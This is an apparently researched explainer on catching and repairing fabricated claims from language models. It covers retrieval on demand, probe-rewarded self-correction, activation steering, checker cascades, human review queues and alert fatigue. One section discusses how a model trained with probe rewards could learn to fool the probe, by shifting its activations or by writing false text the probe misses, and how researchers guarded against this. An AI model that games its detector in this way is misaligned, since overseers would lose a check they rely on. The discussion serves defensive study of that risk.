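Marking doubtful details leaves the reader to check them. Checking all 131 marked details in a set of 1,000, at a minute each, would take more than two hours and find 36 fabrications. A lawyer can look up *Varghese* in a case-law database, but a patient may have no reliable way to check a claim about a drug interaction. If the reader can't check, the mark may protect the operator more than the reader. One participant in *I'm Not Sure, But…* suspected that the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the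 event it is wrong". A link beside each mark would make checking easier, but a system that can find the right page can often use it to check the claim.

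## Can the system repair a flagged answer by retrieving or correcting?

Retrieval can repair many fabrications if the source is good, but a poor source can do more harm than good. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave a model five passages per question from a collection that usually contained the answer. Their figures imply that the passages corrected 73% of the model's wrong answers and spoiled 7% of its right ones. With passages from a general Wikipedia index, the figures were 32% and 24%. A model can also try to correct itself from memory, but it is usually better at withdrawing a false claim than at supplying the true one.

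### How retrieval on demand works

Suppose a probe flags *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* while a model is drafting a brief. The system could then take these steps:

1. Pause the draft at the end of the flagged sentence.
2. Turn the doubtful claim into a search query.
3. Fetch the closest matches from a case-law database and add them to the model's prompt.
4. Have the model rewrite the flagged sentence and leave the earlier text alone.
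5. Check the new sentence against the documents, and withhold it if they don't support it.

The query should include the legal point as well as the case name, because a search for an invented name may find nothing, but searching for the point may still find a real case that supports it. If the detector fires before the model answers, the system can use the question as the query.

Running the same detector again is not enough for the last step. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that standard uncertainty scores may not rise when the retrieved evidence conflicts with the answer.

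Early designs differ mainly in what triggers the search. FLARE retrieves when a token's probability falls below a threshold, then regenerates the text. SeaKR samples several continuations, measures how much their hidden states vary, and retrieves if they vary too much. It then picks the passage that most reduces this variation. Probing-RAG uses a small classifier trained on hidden states to decide whether the model needs another search.

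### Comparisons with always and never retrieving

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods of deciding when to retrieve, all using Llama-3.1-8B and Wikipedia. The table gives results for two of the paper's six datasets, with 500 questions in each. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one page. Maximum entropy is a simple rule that retrieves when the model is very unsure of at least one token in its draft.

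| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy | Searches per question | Model calls | HotpotQA: accuracy | Searches per question | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6% | 0 | 1.0 | 28.6% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always retrieve | 49.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| FLARE | 45.0% | 2.07 | 3.1 | 37.2% | 4.07 | 5.1 |
| SeaKR | 40.6% | 1.00 | 14.6 | 42.4% | 1.76 | 9.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6% | 0.73 | 1.7 | 41.4% | 0.99 | 2.0 |

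Maximum entropy roughly matched always retrieving, since differences of one or two points could be chance. It skipped a quarter of the searches on Natural Questions and almost none on HotpotQA, where the model usually needed retrieval. It did best on TriviaQA, where always retrieving lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%, while maximum entropy raised it to 65.0% and searched for only about one question in five.

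SeaKR shows that a good internal signal doesn't guarantee a good system. On TriviaQA, its scores predicted the model's wrong answers with an AUC of 0.78, better than any other method reported in detail. But it averaged exactly one search per question on all three sets of simple questions, so it probably skipped very few searches, and its sampling required many extra model calls. Its signal was also weaker on HotpotQA, with an AUC of only 0.55.

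A newer design runs a trained probe on each step of the model's reasoning. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, average the hidden states over a finished step at each layer, then measure how far and in what direction that average moves from one layer to the next. These movements are more erratic in steps that contain a factual error. A small neural network turns them into a score, and a high score triggers a search and a rewrite of that step. On medical exam questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.74 with Qwen2.5-7B. It caught 86% of the wrong steps, and half of the steps it flagged were wrong.

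The group tested the system with several sources of medical knowledge. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. JAMA questions are difficult clinical cases from a medical journal, and MedQA questions come from medical exams.

| Questions and source | Never retrieve | Retrieve at every step | Retrieve when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|
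| JAMA, facts written for the test | 50.3% | 53.9% (4.4) | 58.8% (3.0) |
| JAMA, public textbooks | 51.4% | 45.4% (3.9) | 47.6% (2.3) |
| MedQA, public clinical reference | 61.7% | 61.3% (5.6) | 63.5% (1.0) |

The first row shows results with an almost ideal retrieval source. GPT-5.1 wrote the facts after seeing each question, its correct answer and the model's own reasoning, although the group then removed statements that gave the answer away. Retrieving from this source at random steps raised accuracy to 55.3%, so even here the probe's timing accounts for less than half of the gain over no retrieval.

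With ordinary textbooks, every form of retrieval did worse than no retrieval, and the probe helped mainly by reducing the number of searches. The gain on MedQA was 11 questions out of 600, which could be chance. That test also used a better search method and showed the model at most one relevant passage per search. The probe seems useful for avoiding unnecessary searches, but it can't make up for a source that lacks the answer.

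### When retrieved passages turn right answers wrong

Dong and colleagues measured both effects of retrieval on about 2,000 questions in each setting. In their prepared collections, each question comes with a small pool of candidate passages. With their Wikipedia index, the search tool has to find the relevant passages among 3.5 million. The last two columns give the share of all questions on which five passages changed the result.

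| Model and questions | Source | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with five passages | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Prepared | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Prepared | 23.7% | 65.9% | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
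| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Adding the Wikipedia passages made more of the larger model's right answers wrong because it had more right answers to begin with. The newest models may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, but they also answer more questions correctly from memory, so needless retrieval could still make some of those answers wrong.

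These two rates also limit how much any detector can add. A perfect detector would let the system use whichever answer was right, with or without retrieval. It would therefore beat always retrieving by the share of answers that retrieval spoils, and never retrieving by the share that it corrects. If the system can afford to search for every question, then

largest possible gain over the better fixed policy = min(share corrected, share spoiled)

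For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, that is 3.7 percentage points with the prepared passages and 13.2 with Wikipedia. Dong and colleagues' own trigger used the model's confidence in an answer it wrote without documents. With an average of up to two passages per question, the trigger gained 1.1 points over the best simple policy with the prepared passages and 5.1 with Wikipedia. When the simple policy also had the option of using two or three passages for every question, it did better than the trigger on the prepared passages.

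The trigger was more consistently useful when searches were limited. With an average limit of half a passage per question, it beat the best simple policy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. Confidence was much better at predicting whether a first passage would help or harm (AUC 0.63 to 0.74) than at predicting whether to read one passage or five (AUC 0.44 to 0.58).

### When a false alarm is cheap

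If the system abstains, every false alarm removes a correct detail, but retrieving keeps most of them. At a 5% base rate, the earlier probe raises 131 flags per 1,000 details, of which 36 are right. The table shows the estimated difference for these flags, based on the rates at which Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA answers changed.

| Response to the 131 flags | True details shown | False details shown |
|---|---|---|
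| Leave unchanged | 95 | 36 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieve from the prepared passages | 115 | 16 |
| Retrieve from Wikipedia | 83 | 48 |

With the good source, retrieval more than halves the number of false details and adds 20 true ones. With the weak source, acting on the flags leaves more false details than ignoring them. In the earlier example with five possible actions, retrieval was assumed to leave 30% of the expected harm. Here it leaves about 45% with the good source and 130% with the weak one.

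Whether retrieval reduces errors depends on the precision of the flags. Let r be the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Retrieval removes more errors than it adds when

precision > s / (r + s)

This minimum precision is 8.5% for the prepared passages and 43% for Wikipedia, so a probe with 27% precision meets only the first. The estimate assumes that flagged answers change as often as average ones. A model may be more easily misled about details it was already unsure of, which would raise the minimum.

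A false alarm can also do more harm when the system attempts a repair than when it abstains. Instead of just omitting a true date, a repair based on a bad passage can replace it with a false one that seems to have a source. One precaution is to keep the original detail unless a document clearly contradicts it, and to withhold it if the stakes are high and no document supports it. The system also has to distinguish a contradiction from a missing record, which GPT-5.1 often failed to do in Kim and colleagues' citation tests.

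Repair also adds delay. On Dong and colleagues' hardware, Qwen3-8B took 107 milliseconds to answer a TriviaQA question from memory, and 132 milliseconds to retrieve one Wikipedia passage and answer from it. A system that always drafts an answer first must therefore skip retrieval for more than 81% of questions (107/132) to be faster than one that always retrieves. A probe that reads only the question avoids most of this delay but is less accurate. In a long answer with 20 details, the probe discussed earlier would raise two to three flags on average, and each could make the reader wait mid-answer.

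### Correcting claims from memory

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a system that repairs claims without looking anything up, and tested it on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether the claim is fabricated. If the second probe's score reaches 0.7, the system separately prompts the model to decide whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim. The system inserts any correction or retraction directly after the claim, and the model continues writing from there.

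Before training, only 15% of Gemma's attempts to correct a fabrication succeeded, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with web search. When Gemma retracted a fabrication instead, it did so properly 69% of the time. A retraction only has to identify what is wrong, but a correction also needs the true fact, which the model may not have.

The group trained two more probes to predict Gemini's grades, one for corrections and one for retractions. They used these probes' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, with a lower maximum reward for retractions so the model would correct what it could. The group estimates that using Gemini itself for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. After training, the system writes 32 possible repairs for each flag, takes the action used in most of them, and uses the repair with the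 highest probe score.

The full system produced 58% fewer fabrications than the original model. The table breaks this reduction down by source, using averages from the group's detailed results on long factual answers.

| Stage | Fabrications per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no repairs | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, writing with repairs in its text | 9.6 | 35% |
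| After counting what the repairs fixed and damaged | 7.4 | 13% |

Most of the gain came from the effect of earlier repairs on what the model wrote next. After reading its own corrections and retractions, the model made fewer new false claims, and it had fewer errors to build on. It also made about 7% fewer claims overall, which accounts for a small part of the drop. Much of the effect of earlier repairs didn't depend on the training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary on the company's website, reports a 24.9% reduction from this effect when the untrained model wrote the repairs.

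In an average answer, the probes caught 5.4 of the 9.6 fabrications, or 56%. The model corrected 1.2 of those (22%), retracted 1.9 (36%) and mishandled the other 2.3 (42%). About two thirds of all fabrications were therefore not successfully repaired.

The system also changed 0.9 correct claims per answer, because the trained model almost never kept a claim that the probes had flagged. Before training, it kept 29% to 44% of the correct claims that were flagged. Training reduced this because keeping a claim always earned zero reward, while a readable, specific correction earned some reward. The group counts every changed correct claim as a new error, so the 58% figure already accounts for these changes.

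Fabrications are rarer in ordinary use, so the damage could outweigh the direct benefit. The group's figures imply that the probes flagged about 1.8% of the claims that were not fabricated. At that rate, and with 56% recall, 1,000 claims with 50 fabrications would yield about 16 successful repairs and 17 changes to correct claims. With only ten fabrications, they would yield about three successful repairs and 18 changes to correct claims. The repairs might still make the model more careful in the rest of the answer, but the system should let the model keep a claim it has good grounds for.

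About 3% of answers went badly wrong. In one, the model correctly withdrew an invented detail about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. It later disclaimed any knowledge of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written. A lawyer who read that answer might conclude that *Silverthorne* was fabricated, as *Varghese* was.

The other effects of training were small. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes.

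### Does training against a detector make it less reliable?

A model trained with rewards from a probe could learn to evade it. The model might change its activations so that the probe scores false statements as true, or it might write text that scores well but is still false. Operators would then lose both the detector and the benefit of the training.

Prasad and colleagues guarded against the first of these by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training. The copy read the text that the student model wrote, so changes in the student's activations couldn't raise its reward. To discourage unnatural text, they had the original model check whether each repair was readable and specific, and penalized the student for moving too far from a reference version of itself. They also never rewarded the student for avoiding a flag.

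The detector worked about as well after training as before, catching 61% of fabrications in answers without inserted repairs, compared with 62%. The probes that graded repairs worked about equally well on activations from the trained model and from the frozen copy. Gemini's grades also improved, so the training improved more than the probe scores. When the model wrote only one repair per flag, it successfully corrected or retracted 17% of caught fabrications before training and 52% after.

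Even with a frozen copy, the student can still learn to produce false text that the probe misses. The group says that with more training, this might become easier than learning the intended behavior, and they trained for only 360 steps. The choice of grader also matters. In an earlier version of the project, they rewarded the model based on Gemma's own written judgments, which were poor at telling good repairs from bad ones, and the model became more likely to fabricate.

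### Editing the activations directly

If a probe can find a direction in the activations that separates fabrications from correct answers, it seems natural to push the model along that direction while it writes. Researchers call this steering. In its simplest form, the system replaces a hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push.

Roy and colleagues tried this on all seven of their models. They took v from the difference between the average activations for fabricated and correct answers, and applied it at one layer, just before the first word of the answer. They tested six strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

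The group offers two explanations. The direction may accompany fabrication without causing it, or the edit may have been too limited to work. The complete absence of corrections somewhat supports the second, because even random changes to the answers should occasionally have produced a right one. A simpler obstacle is that pushing a model towards "correct" does not give it a fact it never learned.

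*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML 2026) tested more selective edits on Qwen3.6-27B by changing features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-encodes the activations. One feature separated entities the model knew from those it didn't with an AUC of 0.81, but changing it did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse.

Vicentino then switched off 200 features together. This had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than switching off random features, but it made fabrication worse. In Claude's grading, the share of wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of right answers fell from 8% to zero.

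Both tests are too narrow to rule out steering. Roy and colleagues did not try larger models, or edits at several layers or positions. They also counted only correct answers as successes, so an edit that made a model admit uncertainty would have counted as a failure. Vicentino's result comes from one model that rarely answered correctly even before the edit. A more useful test would apply an edit only when the detector fires, and count the fabrications corrected or withheld as well as the correct answers lost.

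## When should a flagged answer go to a second checker or a person?

A flagged answer should go to a second automatic checker when the harm the check is likely to prevent outweighs the expense of running it. It should go to a person when that person is likely to do better than the system on that case, by enough to justify their time. Sending every flag to a person is usually impractical, because most flags are false alarms when fabrications are rare.

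### Two thresholds

A cascade is a chain of checkers in which the first screens every case and passes only some to a second that needs more resources. Kramár and colleagues define a cascade with two thresholds on a probe's score.

| Probe's score | What the system does |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Accepts the answer |
| Between the thresholds | Asks a second checker, in their case a prompted language model |
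| At or above the upper threshold | Acts on the flag without asking |

The costs determine where the thresholds belong. As before, accepting an answer costs p·C_FN on average and acting on a flag costs (1 − p)·C_FP, where p is the chance of fabrication, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. If a second check costs k and always gives the right verdict, checking is cheapest when

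k / C_FN < p < 1 − k / C_FP

If the loss is 100 for a missed fabrication, 20 for a disturbed correct answer and 1 for a check, the system should check whenever the probability of fabrication is between 1% and 95%. If the loss for a check is 10, the range shrinks to between 10% and 50%. If it is above about 17, checking is never worthwhile and the system needs only one threshold. A second checker that makes mistakes also narrows the range.

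Some cascades have no upper threshold, so the first stage can escalate a case but never block an answer by itself. A false alarm from that stage then triggers one check instead of disturbing an answer, which reduces the loss from 20 to 1 in this example. Escalating a group of flags is worthwhile even if only 2% of them are right.

### Cascades tested for misuse

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tested probes that pass suspicious cases to a language model, but they used them to catch misuse rather than fabrication. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade that sent about 8% of queries from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The weighting penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. That figure may come from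 a setting with fewer escalations, because sending Flash 8% of queries would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them, if the escalated queries were of average length. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings.

Consulting Flash more often than the best setting required made the results worse. Flash was more accurate than the probe overall, but it wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions, compared with the probe's 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro costs more than Flash and did worse as the second stage. Google has deployed misuse probes in Gemini, but the cascade results come from test sets.

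Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which a linear probe scores Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. In a month-long shadow deployment on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of queries and the full system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many queries as the full system flagged.

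The group compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original 2025 system. But the paper's comparison table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, so the improvement may be much smaller than that comparison suggests. An earlier two-stage version without a probe flagged even less traffic, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computation.

A fabrication detector would need to flag more than 0.05% of answers. If 2% of answers contain a fabrication, flagging 0.05% would catch at most one fabrication in 40.

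The closest evidence on invented citations comes from Kim and colleagues' citation-checking cascade. Its rule-based program settled 882 of 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to a language model. The table shows how much this arrangement affects the results.

| Arrangement | Fakes caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6, free to use the program when it chooses | 99.0% | 43.1% |
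| Program first, Sonnet 4.6 for unsettled references | 99.0% | 3.7% |

The last two rows use the same program and model. The group ran them months apart, and hosted models can change in that time, but such a change is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 40 points. As noted earlier, the 3.7% is a best case.

Cascades can also lose information. *Grounding Probes* tested one in which a text-based detector's score was final for about 54% of responses and a probe's score replaced it for the rest. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.026 to 0.042 lower than for the detector alone. The detector's and probe's scores were not directly comparable, so no single final threshold suited both sets of responses. Averaging the two scores for every response worked better and raised the AUC from 0.864 for the detector alone to 0.924. A separate final threshold for the escalated responses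 might also have solved the problem. Averaging requires running both checkers on every response, which is practical for two small models but not when the second checker is a large model or a person.

### The workload for fabrication

The table assumes that a service produces a million answers, that 2% of them are fabricated, and that a person spends three minutes on each flag that reaches them. The first column uses the probe from earlier sections, with 72% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The second adds a checker that keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. The third lowers the probe's threshold, raising recall to 85% and the false-positive rate to 25%. The rates in all three columns are also assumptions.

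| | Probe alone | Probe and second stage | Lower probe threshold and second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from the probe | 112,400 | 112,400 | 262,000 |
| Flags that reach people | 112,400 | 17,860 | 27,550 |
| Share of those that are right | 13% | 73% | 56% |
| Hours of review | 5,620 | 893 | 1,378 |
| Share of all fabrications caught | 72% | 65% | 77% |

With the original threshold, the second stage saves 4,727 hours of review but discards 1,440 real fabrications, or one for every 3.3 hours saved. Lowering the probe's threshold lets the system catch more fabrications than the probe alone in about a quarter of the review time, but the second checker then has to examine 262,000 answers. If that checker is a language model that costs a cent per answer, the checks cost $2,620.

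The second stage reviews only flagged answers, so it can't catch fabrications that the probe missed. *MAM-AI* (2026) evaluates a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, using a detector called Lynx to screen answers and GPT-5 to examine the ones Lynx flagged. For the deployed version, Lynx flagged at least 132 of 2,989 answers, and GPT-5 agreed that 99 of them, or 3.3% of all answers, contradicted their sources or added unsupported claims. When GPT-5 also examined 50 answers that Lynx had passed, the results implied a rate of 23% across all answers. *MAM-AI* treats the higher figure as unreliable because GPT-5 also penalized sound advice that was missing from the source passages, but Lynx did miss some real errors.

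### When both checkers make the same mistakes

The workload table assumes that the second checker's mistakes are independent of the probe's. Suppose the second checker would wrongly flag 5% of all correct answers, or 49,000 of the 980,000. If the mistakes are independent, only 4,900 of these are among the 98,000 correct answers that the probe flagged. But both checkers may wrongly flag a genuine court case because few documents mention it. If all 49,000 were among the probe's false alarms, people would receive 61,960 flags, of which 21% would be right, and would need 3,098 hours to review them.

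Misses that the probe and the second checker share do less harm in a cascade. If the second checker would miss only fabrications that the probe has already missed, recall stays at 72%.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured a second check that did about as badly as this worst case. GPT-5.4 answered cardiology questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from the guidelines. They examined all 606 claims that the smaller model rejected and found that 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's own errors. The other 87 conflicted with a different source or a different version of the guidelines.

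A second judge upheld 79% to 85% of the true hallucinations, but also 52% of the first checker's errors. If the second stage in the workload example kept 80% of true flags and 52% of false ones, people would receive about 62,500 flags, of which 18% would be right. The system would save 44% of the review time but catch only 58% of fabrications.

Running the same check several times can also help. A single run of the cardiology system caught only 36% to 41% of true hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. An operator can flag a claim if any run rejects it, which raises recall but also collects the false alarms from every run, or only if every run rejects it, which raises precision.

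Adding checks doesn't always make the surviving answers more reliable. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a chain in which an answer must pass every check. Some wrong answers almost always pass, and each check also rejects some right ones. In one example, reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62% after 20. A calculation that assumes independent errors predicts 99.999%.

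A second checker should use different evidence from the first, if possible. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, and that combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. For the *Varghese* citation, searching court records would be a better second check than asking a similar model whether the case sounds real.

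### When a person would do better

A system's doubt about an answer is not enough reason to send it to a person, because the person may know even less. Madras et al. (2018) developed an approach called learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to leave to a human decision-maker. Suppose the system would be right on a case with probability m and the person with probability h. If a wrong answer does harm L and a review costs c, asking the person is worthwhile when

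(h − m) · L > c

Suppose a system flags two details and is 40% likely to be right about each. One is a court case, which a lawyer with a database can verify 99% of the time. The other is the date of a medieval tax, which a reviewer without suitable sources would get right only 35% of the time. A rule based on the system's confidence treats them the same, but only the court case should go to a person. For the tax, the system should search for evidence or withhold the date.

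To apply the rule, the system has to predict when the person will be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use samples of the expert's past decisions to train a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should handle each case. They treat this as a cost-sensitive learning problem, in which the penalty for each choice depends on who would have been right. Training the two together lets the classifier concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. Operators of large language models usually can't retrain the model for this purpose, but they can keep it fixed and train only the rule for deferring.

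Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a simple version of escalation with real reviewers. They asked people and an AI system to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users was accurate. The AI system searched the web and gave 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with it. People decided the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower.

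| Who decided | Accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People, by majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| People on the 280, AI system on the rest | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, but people saw the AI system's search results and evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI system overall, so sending them every sentence would have lowered accuracy by seven points. They helped because the AI system's accuracy fell much further than theirs on the doubtful sentences. Once the confidence threshold rose above about 0.74, people received so many sentences that the two together were no more accurate than the AI system alone. The group chose the 0.62 threshold after seeing results on the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller.

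The net gain of 30 correct verdicts took about 61 hours of work. People rated each of the 280 sentences an average of 5.5 times, at about 25 ratings an hour. Two hours per additional correct verdict is worth spending to check a dosage, but not to check a film's release date.

The last row of the table may overstate the value of showing evidence, because some of those reviewers had practiced in earlier rounds. In a comparison of groups working over the same period, evidence raised individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences by only four points, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Showing the AI system's verdict and reasoning led people to rely too much on that verdict. In a later round, when unassisted reviewers had become more accurate, showing evidence made no clear difference. The best rule for deferring can change as reviewers gain experience, so an operator has to keep measuring their accuracy as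 well as the model's.

### When there are more flags than reviewers

If the million answers in the workload example arrive every week and each reviewer can check flags for 30 hours a week, the probe alone would require about 187 reviewers and the two-stage system about 30. With only 25 reviewers, the operator could check 15,000 of the two-stage system's 17,860 weekly flags. The backlog would grow by 2,860 every week, so the operator would need a way to decide which flags people check.

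Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose this ranking:

priority = chance of error × chance that review can fix it × harm / cost of review

The table applies it to four invented cases, measuring the cost of review in minutes.

| Flagged detail | Chance of error | Chance that review fixes it | Harm | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 15% | 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 13.5 |
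| Court case in a brief | 60% | 100% | 100 | 5 | 12 |
| Film release date | 90% | 100% | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Quotation with no known source | 70% | 10% | 100 | 20 | 0.35 |

Ranking by the detector's score would put the film first and the drug dose last.

Park and colleagues tested their ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, after introducing controlled errors into half of them. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, their ranking selected 144 wrong answers and a ranking based on risk alone selected 142. But the available evidence could correct about 102 of the errors their ranking selected, compared with 43 for risk alone. Their ranking left 72% of all wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88% for risk alone.

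No people took part, and the researchers set the values for harm and fixability themselves. Their ranking left more serious errors in place because the easiest errors to correct were mostly wrong numbers, which they had rated less harmful. They also gave no credit for removing a claim that a reviewer couldn't correct. For fabrications, removal should count as a successful review, since a lawyer can delete *Varghese* from a brief without finding a replacement. The unsourced quotation in the table would then rank higher.

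The length of the queue matters too. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) treat each review as adding to the wait for later cases. The system should defer an answer when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of review + cost of the extra waiting

Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 5, and each case costs 0.5 for every minute it waits. Reviewers have a 50% chance of finishing a case in any given minute. With an empty queue, an extra case adds an expected waiting cost of 0.5, so the system should send an answer for review if its chance of error is above 5.5%. With 20 cases already waiting, the expected waiting cost is 20.5 and the cut-off rises to 25.5%. With 40 waiting, the cut-off is 45.5%. These figures ignore later arrivals, which would raise the cut-offs further.

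Saketos and colleagues tested their method with Qwen models on math and medical questions, using simulated experts who always gave the right answer. Accounting for the queue made little difference when reviewers kept up, but it became essential when cases accumulated.

They also address a problem with learning from reviews. The system gets feedback on an answer only if it sends that answer to a person. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop sending such answers for review and never detect that many are wrong. Their method therefore uses a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, which starts at zero for each confidence level and rises as reviews accumulate. The random audits of unflagged answers described earlier would also reveal the problem, and would keep working after the system had settled on a threshold.

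### While a case waits

The system also needs a default for cases that nobody has reviewed yet. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system must release the answer if the queue is full. That may be acceptable for trivia, but it means users receive the riskiest unreviewed answers when reviewers are busiest. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* recommends never counting a claim as supported while its status is unknown. Under that rule, a citation awaiting review must look different to the reader from one that has passed.

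Whether to show the claim in the meantime depends on the harm it could do and the harm caused by delay. Suppose withholding a claim until the next day does the user 2 units of harm. In the workload example, a flag from the probe alone is 13% likely to be right. If believing a fabrication does 100 units of harm, showing the claim has an expected harm of 13, so the system should withhold it. If believing a fabrication does only 10 units, the expected harm is 1.3, and showing the claim with a mark of doubt is better. After the second stage, the flag is 73% likely to be right, which raises the expected harm to 7.3, so the system should withhold the claim even when a fabrication would do only 10 units of harm.

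The rest of the answer usually doesn't have to wait for the review. A drafting tool can deliver the brief with *Varghese* left blank and a note that a reviewer is checking a citation. The note should also include when the review will finish, so that the lawyer can look up the case themselves if the filing is due sooner.

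## What do false alarms do to the people who receive them?

People who receive many false alarms often start to dismiss true ones too. Hospital doctors override most of their software's warnings, and staff at a group of New York clinics accepted a smaller share of reminders the more they received. Laboratory experiments suggest that people ignore far fewer alarms when they can check each one, but they may stop checking if most alarms turn out to be right. Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine, aviation and the laboratory. It is hard to find studies that follow reviewers of flagged AI text, or of AI-generated security alerts, for long enough to observe fatigue.

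### Why doctors override alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug, or that the dose is too high. The doctor overrides the alert by going ahead anyway. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or physicians used patients' records and published guidelines to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

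| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Drug unsuitable for an older patient | 2% to 87% | 14% to 57% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 74% to 97% | 27% to 88% |

Alert fatigue is declining attention among people who receive many alerts, most of them unhelpful. A high override rate doesn't prove it, because overriding an alert can be appropriate. In one study in the review, by Nanji et al., doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. The judges considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides (below the range in the review's summary). So about 6% of all allergy alerts led to an inappropriate override, compared with 69% of kidney alerts.

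Two studies of an emergency department in Seoul show how much the measured override rate depends on how overrides are counted. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, used computer logs and found that doctors overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, later read the patient records for 382 alerts of 20 kinds that doctors often overrode. In 182 of these cases, the doctor appeared from the log to have followed the alert. But in about 155 of them, the doctor seems to have placed the same order again within 48 hours. Counting those repeat orders as overrides, the override rate in the sample was 92.9%.

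Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient, and the doctors overrode 15 of those 28. The reviewers considered 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, about the same as the 92.7% a doctor would have achieved by ignoring every alert. The sample was not typical of all alerts, and the reviewers often disagreed about which responses were appropriate. Still, the result shows why an operator should measure how many true alarms people act on, as well as how often their decisions are right.

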